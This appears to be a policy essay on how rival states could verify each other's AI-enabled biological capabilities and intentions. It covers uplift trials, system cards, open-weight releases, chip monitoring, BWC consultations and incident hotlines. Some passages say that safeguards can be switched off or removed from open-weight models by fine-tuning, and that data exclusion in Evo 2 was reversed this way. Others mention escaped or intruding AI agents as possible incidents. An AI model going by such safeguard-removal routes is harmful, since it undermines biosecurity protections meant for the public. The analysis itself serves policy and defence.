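It is much harder to show who can use a model without safeguards. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, programs that block suspicious questions and answers. Some companies also limit how quickly the public can use AI agents that operate biological tools, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). But these safeguards are for customers, and developers can switch the classifiers off for people they trust. State A mainly wants to know whether State B's army has a version without safeguards, and B cannot easily prove that it doesn't.

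Tests of a model provide almost no evidence about a state's intent. Vaccine designers and weapon designers want the same models, so a state is about as likely to have such a model whether or not it is developing biological weapons.

Capability still matters to A because it affects how much harm a weapons programme could do. If tests convinced A that this harm was half what it had feared, A would need about half as much reassurance before it stopped hedging, and about four times as much if they showed that the harm was four times as great. An honest disclosure can therefore calm or frighten A without telling it anything about B's intentions.

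### What companies and researchers have published

The largest American AI companies publish thresholds of biological capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help people with basic training to create a known biological threat, and the "Critical" threshold if it could enable experts to create a dangerous new one. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar lower threshold, and a higher one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. That year both companies began applying the safeguards for the lower threshold to some new models, because they could no longer rule out that the models had reached it.

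Developers report their test results in system cards, which they publish alongside a model. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who used AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet, but none of the plans was fully viable.

Other disclosures are less detailed. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a programming model from Meta that is open-weight, meaning the files needed to run it are published and anyone can download and modify them. The report says the model did no better than similar open models at finding errors in laboratory protocols or answering questions about genetic sequences.

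Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with the company's Beam model and ten did so with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material help, but also said that the trial was too small for statistical significance and had an outlier. Because nobody in the trial worked without a model, the results can indicate how Beam compares with Kimi K3, but the conclusion that neither helps materially has to rest on how poor the plans were.

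The best evidence about practical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave about half of them the internet and leading language models from three companies, without safety classifiers, and gave the others only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers provided no teachers or protocols, and participants had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

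Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with anything from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with the models did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with the models than without, and 69% of those with the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the control group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values included no benefit.

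The participants' chat transcripts help explain this. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, which involves joining and copying pieces of DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with access to the models came to have a lower opinion of them, while those without access became more confident that the models would have helped.

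Novices do much better when the work stays on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued in 2025 that experts exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill, and reported that models available at the time could guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites their work alongside studies of AI agents and laboratory automation, and notes that none of these demonstrates the whole path to a weapon.

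Biological design tools raise a different concern, because they can propose organisms that do not exist in nature. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using two such tools, Evo and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a well-known phage, tested about 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses. Black and colleagues later found that Evo 2 could produce working phages with sequences close to known ones. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. A new sequence is not necessarily dangerous, and a designed pathogen would have to do several difficult things at once.

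### Why tests on novices say little about a state

The novices mostly failed at things that a state programme already does well. A state can hire virologists who know how to grow cells, give them years rather than weeks, and replace those who perform poorly. It can also remove a model's safeguards, train the model on secret data and connect it to laboratory robots. The trial tested whether AI could turn an amateur into a threat, which is important, but state A needs to know what AI could add to state B's programme.

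Chan and colleagues think that states may gain less from AI in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a project from 5% to 7%, and an expert team's from 50% to 60%. The novice's relative gain is larger, at 40% compared with 20%, but the team gains ten percentage points to the novice's two and was already far more dangerous.

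Limited evidence suggests that AI models can help experts. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found that the model improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. In later work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI used GPT-5 to improve a molecular cloning protocol over several rounds of real experiments, and the model introduced a new mechanism. Cloning was the same task in which models had failed to help novices. Both results can be true, because skilled people can carry out good suggestions and discard bad ones. However, OpenAI was reporting on its own product and on a single simple system.

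Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial comparing expert teams with and without AI. One of Active Site's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, says researchers should start piloting such studies now. They will be harder than trials with novices, because experts are scarce, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work may be dangerous. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

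If these studies succeed, their results will be more useful to state A but also more sensitive. A government may be much more willing to announce that amateurs cannot build viruses with its models than to announce how much faster its best virologists now work. Experts at a 2025 roundtable suggested publishing the general findings and passing sensitive details to selected people through protected channels, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). They were discussing domestic oversight, but two governments could share information with each other in the same way.

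### What governments could exchange

In December 2025, American, Chinese, Russian and Indian institutions were among the endorsers of *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) by INHR, a non-profit based in the United States and Geneva. The 20 recommendations grew out of a dialogue among experts from these four countries and others. They include that governments should share best practices for safety tests, name an official contact point for AI and biology, and consider when to restrict open-weight models. The recommendations do not commit any government, but the endorsements from Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security show that Chinese and American specialists can agree on a fairly detailed list.

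Governments and companies have tried parts of this already, mostly without China.

| Arrangement | Nearest existing example | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging test methods | A network of national AI institutes, founded in 2024 | Ten founding members, including the US, UK, EU and Japan, but not China |
| Joint testing | Tests of two American models in late 2024, which included biology | The US and UK institutes |
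| Notice that a model has crossed a threshold | A legal duty to notify the European Commission of very large models | Companies and a regulator |
| Outside review of unredacted reports | Reviews by organisations such as METR | Companies and reviewers they have agreed to |
| Shared rules for open-weight models | The recommendations of December 2025 | Non-governmental organisations |

American companies publish most of the detailed system cards. The US government's AI institute has tested Chinese models, beginning with DeepSeek's in September 2025, and published the results. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy that also endorsed the INHR text, published a risk framework in July 2025 with thresholds for biological threats. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models for biological risks. Disclosure also varies within each country. DeepSeek has published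 little about biological threats, and Meta's card for Llama 4 mentions a trial with novices without giving the results. Neither government publishes a list of the models its military biologists use.

Exchanging test methods would be the easiest first step, because neither side would have to reveal a model. A score means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried. A model that can search the internet, run software and make repeated attempts will do better than the same model answering once, and fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised data, may raise its score further. Two governments could agree on these conditions and on harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. INHR also recommends testing models together with the robots and tools that people connect to them. But either government could run the agreed tests unobserved and lie about the scores.

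Joint testing is meant to prevent this, and might go as follows.

1. A and B agree on the tasks, the tools that the model may use and the time it gets. Each side keeps some questions secret until the day.
2. B loads its model onto a computer that both sides have examined, and records the model's hash.
3. The computer runs only software that both sides have approved. A's experts never see the model's files, and B's never see A's questions in advance.
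4. Both sides sign a short summary of the results.
5. When B releases a model to the public, A checks that its hash matches.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the hardware that steps 2 and 3 would need, a protected part of a chip that lets approved software run without exposing anyone's secrets. They expect basic versions soon, but doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A state could also cheat more simply, by submitting a weaker model for testing and withholding its best one. The hash prevents B from doing this with a model it sells to the public, but not with a secret model for the army, because there would be no public version to compare with the one tested.

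A and B could notify each other of models that cross a threshold, much as nuclear states give notice of some missile tests beforehand. They would define the threshold by performance on agreed tests. Each would give notice within, say, 30 days, stating what the model can do, which organisations may use it and what safeguards it has. Suppose an innocent state would give notice of 90% of its powerful biological models and a violator 60%, because the violator keeps the rest for its weapons scientists. A notice has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67 and lowers A's estimate from 7.3% to about 5%. If A instead discovers a model that B never mentioned, the ratio is 4 (0.4 / 0.1) and A's estimate rises to about 24%. Most of the value comes from the second case, which requires A to be able to discover the model.

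System cards often leave out biological details that might help someone build a weapon, so readers have to trust the developer's summary. An independent panel could read the full version in a secure room and say publicly whether the testers removed the safeguards, whether they used experts as well as novices, and whether the results support the conclusion. METR published such a review of an Anthropic report in October 2025, although that report was about AI sabotage, not biology. The hard part would be choosing reviewers that a government like A would trust. If A were China, it would discount Americans' review of an American company, and the United States would discount a Chinese review of a Chinese company. A panel with members from both countries and a few others could be more persuasive, and the list of INHR endorsers could help identify them.

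### Open-weight models

If state B releases a model with open weights, state A can download and test it without permission, as Reflection did with Kimi K3, so B has little scope to lie about what that model can do. But everyone else can also use the model without safeguards, because users can remove them with some further training.

Many biological design tools are open in this way. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools that the survey covered in detail, 82.5% had at least one open component, and 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open. Developers were no more likely to restrict tools that could be misused than other tools.

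Some developers have tried to make open tools safer by restricting their training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded data on viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 such viruses, and the model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Excluding data therefore does more to delay a capable laboratory, such as a state weapons programme, than to stop it.

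A shared rule might require developers to fine-tune a model for biology themselves before release, test the result, and withhold the model if it crosses an agreed threshold. OpenAI did this testing before it released an open-weight model in August 2025. Testing beforehand matters because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. With a closed model, according to the METR post, a company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak. INHR only asks governments to consider whether to limit access to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

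Goldsmith argues in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* that both countries should want common norms because the risks are not confined to either one. His two concrete proposals are better American intelligence about biological threats, some of it shared with China, and common standards for screening laboratory work. Both could be useful, but neither is a rule about when to release a model. The common interest he describes is also mainly to keep these tools from terrorists. Even a release rule that fully achieved this would do little to reassure one state about another's army, which can train its own model or keep a private copy of one that its government withheld from everyone else.

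### Verifying AI development through chips and data centres

Several researchers have proposed that states check each other's AI development by monitoring the specialised chips it needs. Few companies can make these chips, and a large AI model needs thousands of them in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. In this respect, AI seems more like nuclear weapons, which also require distinctive materials and factories, than like biology.

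Scher and Thiergart explain how a state could verify that a rival is not training a very large model. Inspectors would count the rival's chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. The data centre would record everything the chips did, and inspectors would check the record by repeating some of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted. If the declared work accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would remain to train a secret large model.

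*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six sources of evidence that could support such checks. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips did, devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data passing through, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence gathering. The methods that rely on people could begin fairly soon, but the hardware methods need substantial research before they could withstand a determined cheat. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods they review are years from being ready.

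Even if all of this works, whether it would reveal a biological weapons programme depends on how much computing a biological model needs. For most models of this kind, researchers estimate the number of arithmetic operations used in training as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of pieces of data the model is trained on. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, so its training took about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers of the biggest language models seldom publish the equivalent figures, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4.

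| Model | Training operations | Time on 1,000 modern AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024), a biological design tool | About 10²² | Less than a day |
| Evo 2 (2025), largest version | About 2 × 10²⁴ | About two months |
| Grok 4 (2025), a language model | About 5 × 10²⁶ | About 40 years |

(The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Real training is often less efficient.)

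Grok 4 therefore took over 200 times as much computing as Evo 2, which was exceptionally large for a biological model. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, almost 50 times as many as Evo 2 took. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This would have covered Evo 2 but not the original Evo, one of the two tools used to design the working phages. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

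Baker and colleagues say their methods are for large-scale AI, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Evo 2, trained on about 2,000 chips, is near the lower end of this range. But they also suggest that it may be more practical to monitor only operations with hundreds of thousands of chips, which would exclude every publicly described biological design tool. They note that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses.

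Fine-tuning is even harder to detect because it can take very little computing. If each of the 110 viruses in the Evo 2 experiment had a genome of 30,000 letters, and the model processed them all ten times, it would have processed 33 million letters. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the original training data, and the computing needed falls in the same proportion, so a few chips at an ordinary university could do it.

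Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such work would bring thousands of hospitals, companies and universities under international monitoring. Some of the evidence would also be weaker, because power sensors could miss a small project within their margin of error, and a secret known to five people is less likely to reach a whistleblower than one known to five hundred. Nearly every state with a biological weapons programme could therefore pass chip monitoring, so a clean result would have a likelihood ratio near 1, meaning it would be almost no evidence that a state had no such programme.

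Chip monitoring could still help A detect whether B was secretly training a language model much more capable than any it had disclosed. Such a model might be the best scientific assistant a weapons laboratory could have. For the smaller tools, A would do better to look for what they require, such as unpublished laboratory measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour. Producing those measurements requires a laboratory with staff, animals and supplies, and inspectors have had some success with such places.

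### Whether published scores cause alarm

An official in A who reads that B's model outperforms virologists may conclude that B is preparing for biological war. This would usually be a mistake, because B would have the same model even if it had no weapons programme. But a high score can still give A a sound reason to hedge, because it raises the damage A would expect from such a programme, even if A still thinks one unlikely. Publishing the score may also interest people who had not considered biological weapons before. *LLM Novice Uplift* acknowledges this "attention hazard" and defends publishing anyway. Publicity can also help ambitious people inside a government get funding. Ovchinnikov, for example, would have found an American report on AI-designed viruses very useful when he asked the Politburo for money.

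Recent experience suggests that partial results cause more alarm than full ones. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Results like this led many specialists to expect AI to help novices a great deal in the laboratory. The Active Site trial surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the risk, according to METR. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters who saw the trial's results and one another's predictions agreed much more closely about biological risk than they had before.

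Those forecasters had volunteered to revise their opinions in public, which defence ministries rarely do. They were also estimating the danger from human-caused outbreaks in general, not judging a rival. The result is an encouraging sign that careful readers use good data well, but it is weak evidence of how a suspicious government would read a rival's own account of its models.

A disclosure should at least make it easy to interpret the results carefully. It can state how experts and novices performed without the model, whether anyone tested the model's advice in a laboratory, and how large an effect the study could have missed. Before they know the results, governments should also decide what they will publish. If state B reports its scores for three years and then stops, state A will wonder what the fourth year's score was, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wondered why American physicists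 had stopped writing about fission.

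## Asking, warning and answering: consultations and incident channels

When state B stops publishing its test scores, state A can ask why, which Flyorov could not do. A yearly declaration gives every reader the same information, limited to what the form covers, whereas an answer can address one government's particular doubt at the moment when that doubt might lead it to act. State A can also choose its question, and a violator will struggle to answer a well-chosen one as an innocent state would.

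Governments can ask each other questions through ordinary diplomacy, a treaty's consultation procedure, or an incident channel, which is a standing line for warnings and questions about a dangerous event. All three convey a government's assurances, which can be worth little on their own, as Gorbachev's denials of a Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The value of an answer depends mostly on what the government provides to support it.

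### From a question to the Security Council

Article V of the BWC commits members to consult one another about any problem with the treaty. It doesn't say how, so members worked out a method at their review conferences in 1986 and 1991. Article VI adds a last resort. A dispute that went through every stage would proceed as follows.

1. One member privately asks another about what it has seen, usually through an embassy.
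2. If the answer does not satisfy it, the member can ask Britain, Russia or the United States, which look after the treaty's official texts, to call a formal consultative meeting. They have 30 days to hold a preparatory meeting and 60 days to hold the real one, which is open to all members.
3. The accuser puts its questions and the accused state replies. The meeting can suggest ways of clarifying the facts and ask for expert help, but it decides by consensus, so either party can block a conclusion.
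4. A member that finds another in breach can complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. The Council may open an investigation, with which all members have promised to cooperate. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto one.

A member may skip any of these steps. In half a century, members have held two formal consultative meetings and sent the Council one complaint. Private questions are presumably far more common, but the successful ones rarely become public, since a government that gets a good answer has no reason to publicise its doubt. The known cases therefore probably make consultation look less effective than it is.

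### Sverdlovsk

Reports of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk reached the West through émigrés that autumn. In March 1980, while BWC members held their first review conference, the United States asked the Soviet government what had happened. Moscow replied within days that people had eaten meat from infected animals, but declined to discuss the matter much further.

The lie was believable because natural anthrax was familiar in the region and an innocent government would have told the same story. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented a much fuller version in the United States, describing 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, with 64 deaths. US intelligence agencies did not find this account plausible, but several American scientists did, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent years studying the question.

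Autopsies or a map of the cases would have settled whether the victims had inhaled anthrax or eaten contaminated meat. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had seen damage in the victims' chests that is typical of inhaled anthrax, and they hid tissue and notes when the KGB confiscated the hospital's records. In 1992, after President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been in the daytime on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip, about four kilometres long, that ran downwind from the military site, which contaminated meat would not explain. Sheep and cows had died further along the same line.

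Only some of the scientists became less suspicious, and they were wrong to. The 1988 account was more detailed than the 1980 one but no easier to check, because all the detail came from Soviet officials. If Washington had asked in 1980 for each victim's workplace and home address, Moscow would have had to refuse or invent a consistent set of locations in a city where thousands of people knew the truth.

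### Cuba's insects

On 21 October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner saw an American crop-duster release a mist over western Cuba. Eight weeks later, Cuban farmers found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, in potato fields in Matanzas province. Cuba asked the United States for an explanation in December. In February the United States replied that the aircraft had been on its way to spray drug crops in Colombia, and that the pilot had released smoke so that the airliner's crew would see him.

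Cuba was not satisfied, and in June 1997 it asked Russia to call the treaty's first formal consultative meeting. Members met in Geneva that August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar, and were invited to send in their own assessments. Twelve did, and most saw no link between the flight and the insects. The pest had already spread to several neighbouring islands, so it could have arrived on the wind or in a shipment of plants. In December Soutar reported that members had been unable to reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and partly because too much time had passed.

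Cuba did not withdraw its accusation, but it did not take it to the Security Council either, and the dispute faded, which was a modest success. The American answer was probably true, but by August 1997 nobody could test it. If neutral experts had examined the aircraft's tanks and the pilot's records in the first week, they could have made the answer much more convincing. The procedure allows 60 days just to hold a meeting, which is too slow for evidence of this kind.

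### The laboratories in Ukraine

Since 2005 the US Defense Department has paid to improve Ukrainian laboratories that diagnose human and animal diseases, under a programme originally set up to secure former Soviet weapons materials. Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said the laboratories were developing biological weapons. In June it asked for a formal consultative meeting, which took place in September. Russia presented captured documents, lists of pathogens and an American patent for a drone that could release insects. Ukraine and the United States replied that the work was ordinary public health, and most delegations that spoke agreed. Russia said its main questions remained unanswered. The final report recorded only that members had reached no consensus.

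In October Russia lodged the first complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the three Western votes against it.

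Russia has repeated the accusation ever since, and its stated suspicion has not fallen. The answers may have been poor, but a simpler explanation is that Russia was not asking in order to find out. A government that sincerely wants to know will usually accept even a limited visit. Russia had for years accused a similar American-funded laboratory in Georgia, but it turned down an invitation to join the foreign experts who visited that laboratory in 2018.

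An accused state can test whether its accuser is sincere by asking it to say in advance what evidence would satisfy it. The accuser may still reject that evidence, but other governments will notice. Their opinion is often the one that matters in such a dispute, and in this case the hearing probably did help them judge, if only by showing how weak the Russian evidence was.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

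In September 2026 the United States and China created a new route for questions about AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", avoiding the word "artificial" because President Trump dislikes it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives China's version, which has the same two commitments in almost the same words but keeps the term AI. Both versions describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

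According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade talks and that the trade negotiators lead it, Vice Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States. They held the first session before the summit.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about where their AI dialogue should lead. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called it an important pathway for global AI governance and wanted the UN to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Stan also notes that the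 White House did not define what counts as an incident.

Specialists who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested some definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also said that each government first needs a domestic rule that makes AI companies report serious incidents, and technical staff to run the channel. Without the rule, a government may have nothing to pass on, because it will not know what its companies' models have done.

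Neither announcement mentions biology. A few days before the summit, however, Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for critical threats, including the spread of biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. If that happens, the channel would help the two countries warn each other about terrorists. It would not obviously address state A's worry about what the other government's own scientists are doing.

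### Shenzhen in November

Bessent raised expectations in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump then met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of a summit of Pacific economies.

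Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. This would be broader than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had said what these were or when negotiations would begin.

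The leaders met before the officials did. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next AI session would be on 27 November. So the summit produced a principle about military decisions and a promise of further rules, but left the incident channel without a public threshold or a named contact.

Being part of the trade talks gives the channel powerful sponsors, but also makes it vulnerable to the trade dispute. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, and that the trade truce expires in January. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too, just when the two governments would have most use for it.

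### Hotlines, and calls that nobody answered

The model for such channels is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct teletype link the following year. They chose text over voice because it is easier to translate accurately and gives leaders time to think.

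The link proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, US carrier aircraft took off towards it, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that they were going only to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could watch where the aircraft went. This was close to the ideal use of a channel because the message was specific, sent at once, and about something the other side could see for itself.

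A government can also receive a message and fail to pass it to the right people. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket to study the northern lights, having told Russia and other countries weeks beforehand. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile, and officers brought Yeltsin the case from which he could order a nuclear strike. Since 1988 the United States and Russia have also had Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange routine notices about missiles and inspections around the clock. Constant practice makes a notice more likely to reach the person who needs it.

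American experience with China has been worse. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries opened a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China refused the US defence secretary's request to speak to his counterpart.

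This need not mean that China has something to hide. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak until the leadership has agreed on a line. Some Chinese strategists also object to hotlines because they think a hotline encourages risky behaviour, such as American patrols near China's coast, as a seat belt encourages a reckless driver. This objection has some force for naval patrols but less for an outbreak or an escaped AI agent, since a hotline would hardly encourage anyone to have such an accident. Still, A should expect silence fairly often whether B is guilty or innocent, and so should not treat it as strong evidence of either.

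Calls do get through when both militaries want them to. General Mark Milley, then the senior US military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021. He told the Senate that intelligence reports had led him to believe China feared an American attack, and that he called to say none was coming. A country planning an attack would have given the same assurance. Milley's may have carried a little more weight because the two men had dealt with each other for years, but no Chinese account shows how Beijing interpreted it.

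During Xi's September visit, the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to China's Foreign Ministry (in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump told reporters during the visit that he did not want to share AI work with China: "I'm not looking to open it up." A warning channel can still work under those conditions, because a government can report an accident without handing over a model, but answering a question prompted by suspicion usually requires disclosing more.

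### Experts without authority

Specialists from rival countries often meet when their governments will not or are not yet ready to. Since 2019, researchers from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and security, which has produced a shared glossary of military AI terms. Shared definitions matter because an incident channel depends on both sides understanding "incident" in the same way. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western computer scientists met in Beijing and agreed on a list of red lines, including that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

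In biology, Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worked with a network of science academies on guidelines for scientists' conduct, completed in 2021. China promoted the guidelines among BWC members, but the 2022 review conference ended without endorsing them. The INHR recommendations also have no official standing, but they propose contact points, which the September agreement lacks.

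These meetings seldom reveal secrets, because people who know about a weapons programme either stay away or lie. The Soviet doctors of 1988 were part of an unofficial exchange that misled some of the Americans. But experts can learn how a rival's science normally works, which would help A to judge how unusual B's secret centre is. They also get to know one another, which can be more useful than a formal channel. On 11 January 2020 the virologist Zhang Yongzhen let an Australian colleague, Edward Holmes, publish the genome of the new coronavirus from Wuhan before Chinese authorities had released a sequence. They released one the next day and ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification".

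### An outbreak near the centre

Suppose fourteen people in a town ten kilometres from state B's AI-biology centre develop severe pneumonia within a week. Local doctors have ruled out the usual causes. State A's analysts see online messages about the outbreak, and some suspect that a virus designed at the centre has escaped.

The first difficulty is deciding whether the channel applies. If it covers only AI incidents, B's duty officer can truthfully say that she knows of none, because nobody can tell in the first days whether AI had anything to do with a virus. A workable threshold would use facts that outsiders can observe, so that either government could call without accusing the other. For example, the two governments could agree that either may call when at least five people fall severely ill within 50 kilometres of a laboratory on an agreed list and the cause is still unknown after 48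 hours.

A's duty officer should call B's, confirm the call in writing, and arrange for disease specialists from both countries to talk within the hour, because trade negotiators cannot interpret patients' lung samples. Ministers need to know about the call but should join only if one side thinks it is under attack. A should ask narrow questions: what the agent is, whether any of the patients work at the centre or live with someone who does, and whether the centre has worked with anything related to the agent.

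| Time | What B could send | How A could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | An acknowledgement and the name of a scientist who can answer questions | Call her |
| 12 hours | When each patient fell ill, and roughly where each lives and works | Compare it with local news, online messages and the wind records |
| 24 hours | A draft genome of the virus, if the hospital has a good sample | Compare it with published genomes and with any cases abroad |
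| 1 week | Samples for a laboratory in a third country | That laboratory repeats the sequencing |
| 3 weeks | Blood tests showing whether the centre's staff have had the infection | Outside experts choose whom to test |

This timetable is demanding. Under the International Health Regulations, governments have 24 hours to give the World Health Organization (WHO) a first reply to a query about an outbreak. The WHO asked China about the Wuhan pneumonia cases on 1 January 2020 and got its reply on 3 January. (The United States left the WHO in January 2026, which makes that route less useful to Washington.)

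Sverdlovsk suggests that the map of cases deserves the most attention, because if B had leaked a virus, it would have to falsify the map quickly, before it knew what A had already learned from local people. The genome is easier to fake, since B could send one from an unrelated patient, but a traveller who carried the real virus abroad would expose the lie. B could prepare a stronger answer in advance by giving A, each month, the hash of a file that lists every sequence its design tool has proposed. After an outbreak, software that both sides have approved could search the file for the patients' virus. A matching hash would show that B had not deleted a design since people fell ill, but not that the list was complete to begin with.

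Suppose the chance of a natural outbreak like this near the centre is 10% each year. Suppose also that the chance of a leak that causes one is 2% if the centre makes weapons and 1% if it doesn't, because innocent laboratories have accidents too. The chance of an outbreak is then 12% if the centre makes weapons and 11% if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. An outbreak should therefore raise A's estimate that B has a programme from 7.3% to about 7.9%, which is much less than frightened officials would probably assume.

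If B then shows convincingly that the outbreak was natural, A's estimate returns to 7.3% but goes no lower, because natural outbreaks are equally likely around both kinds of centre. A good answer removes only the doubt that the outbreak raised, so A still has its earlier doubt and still hedges.

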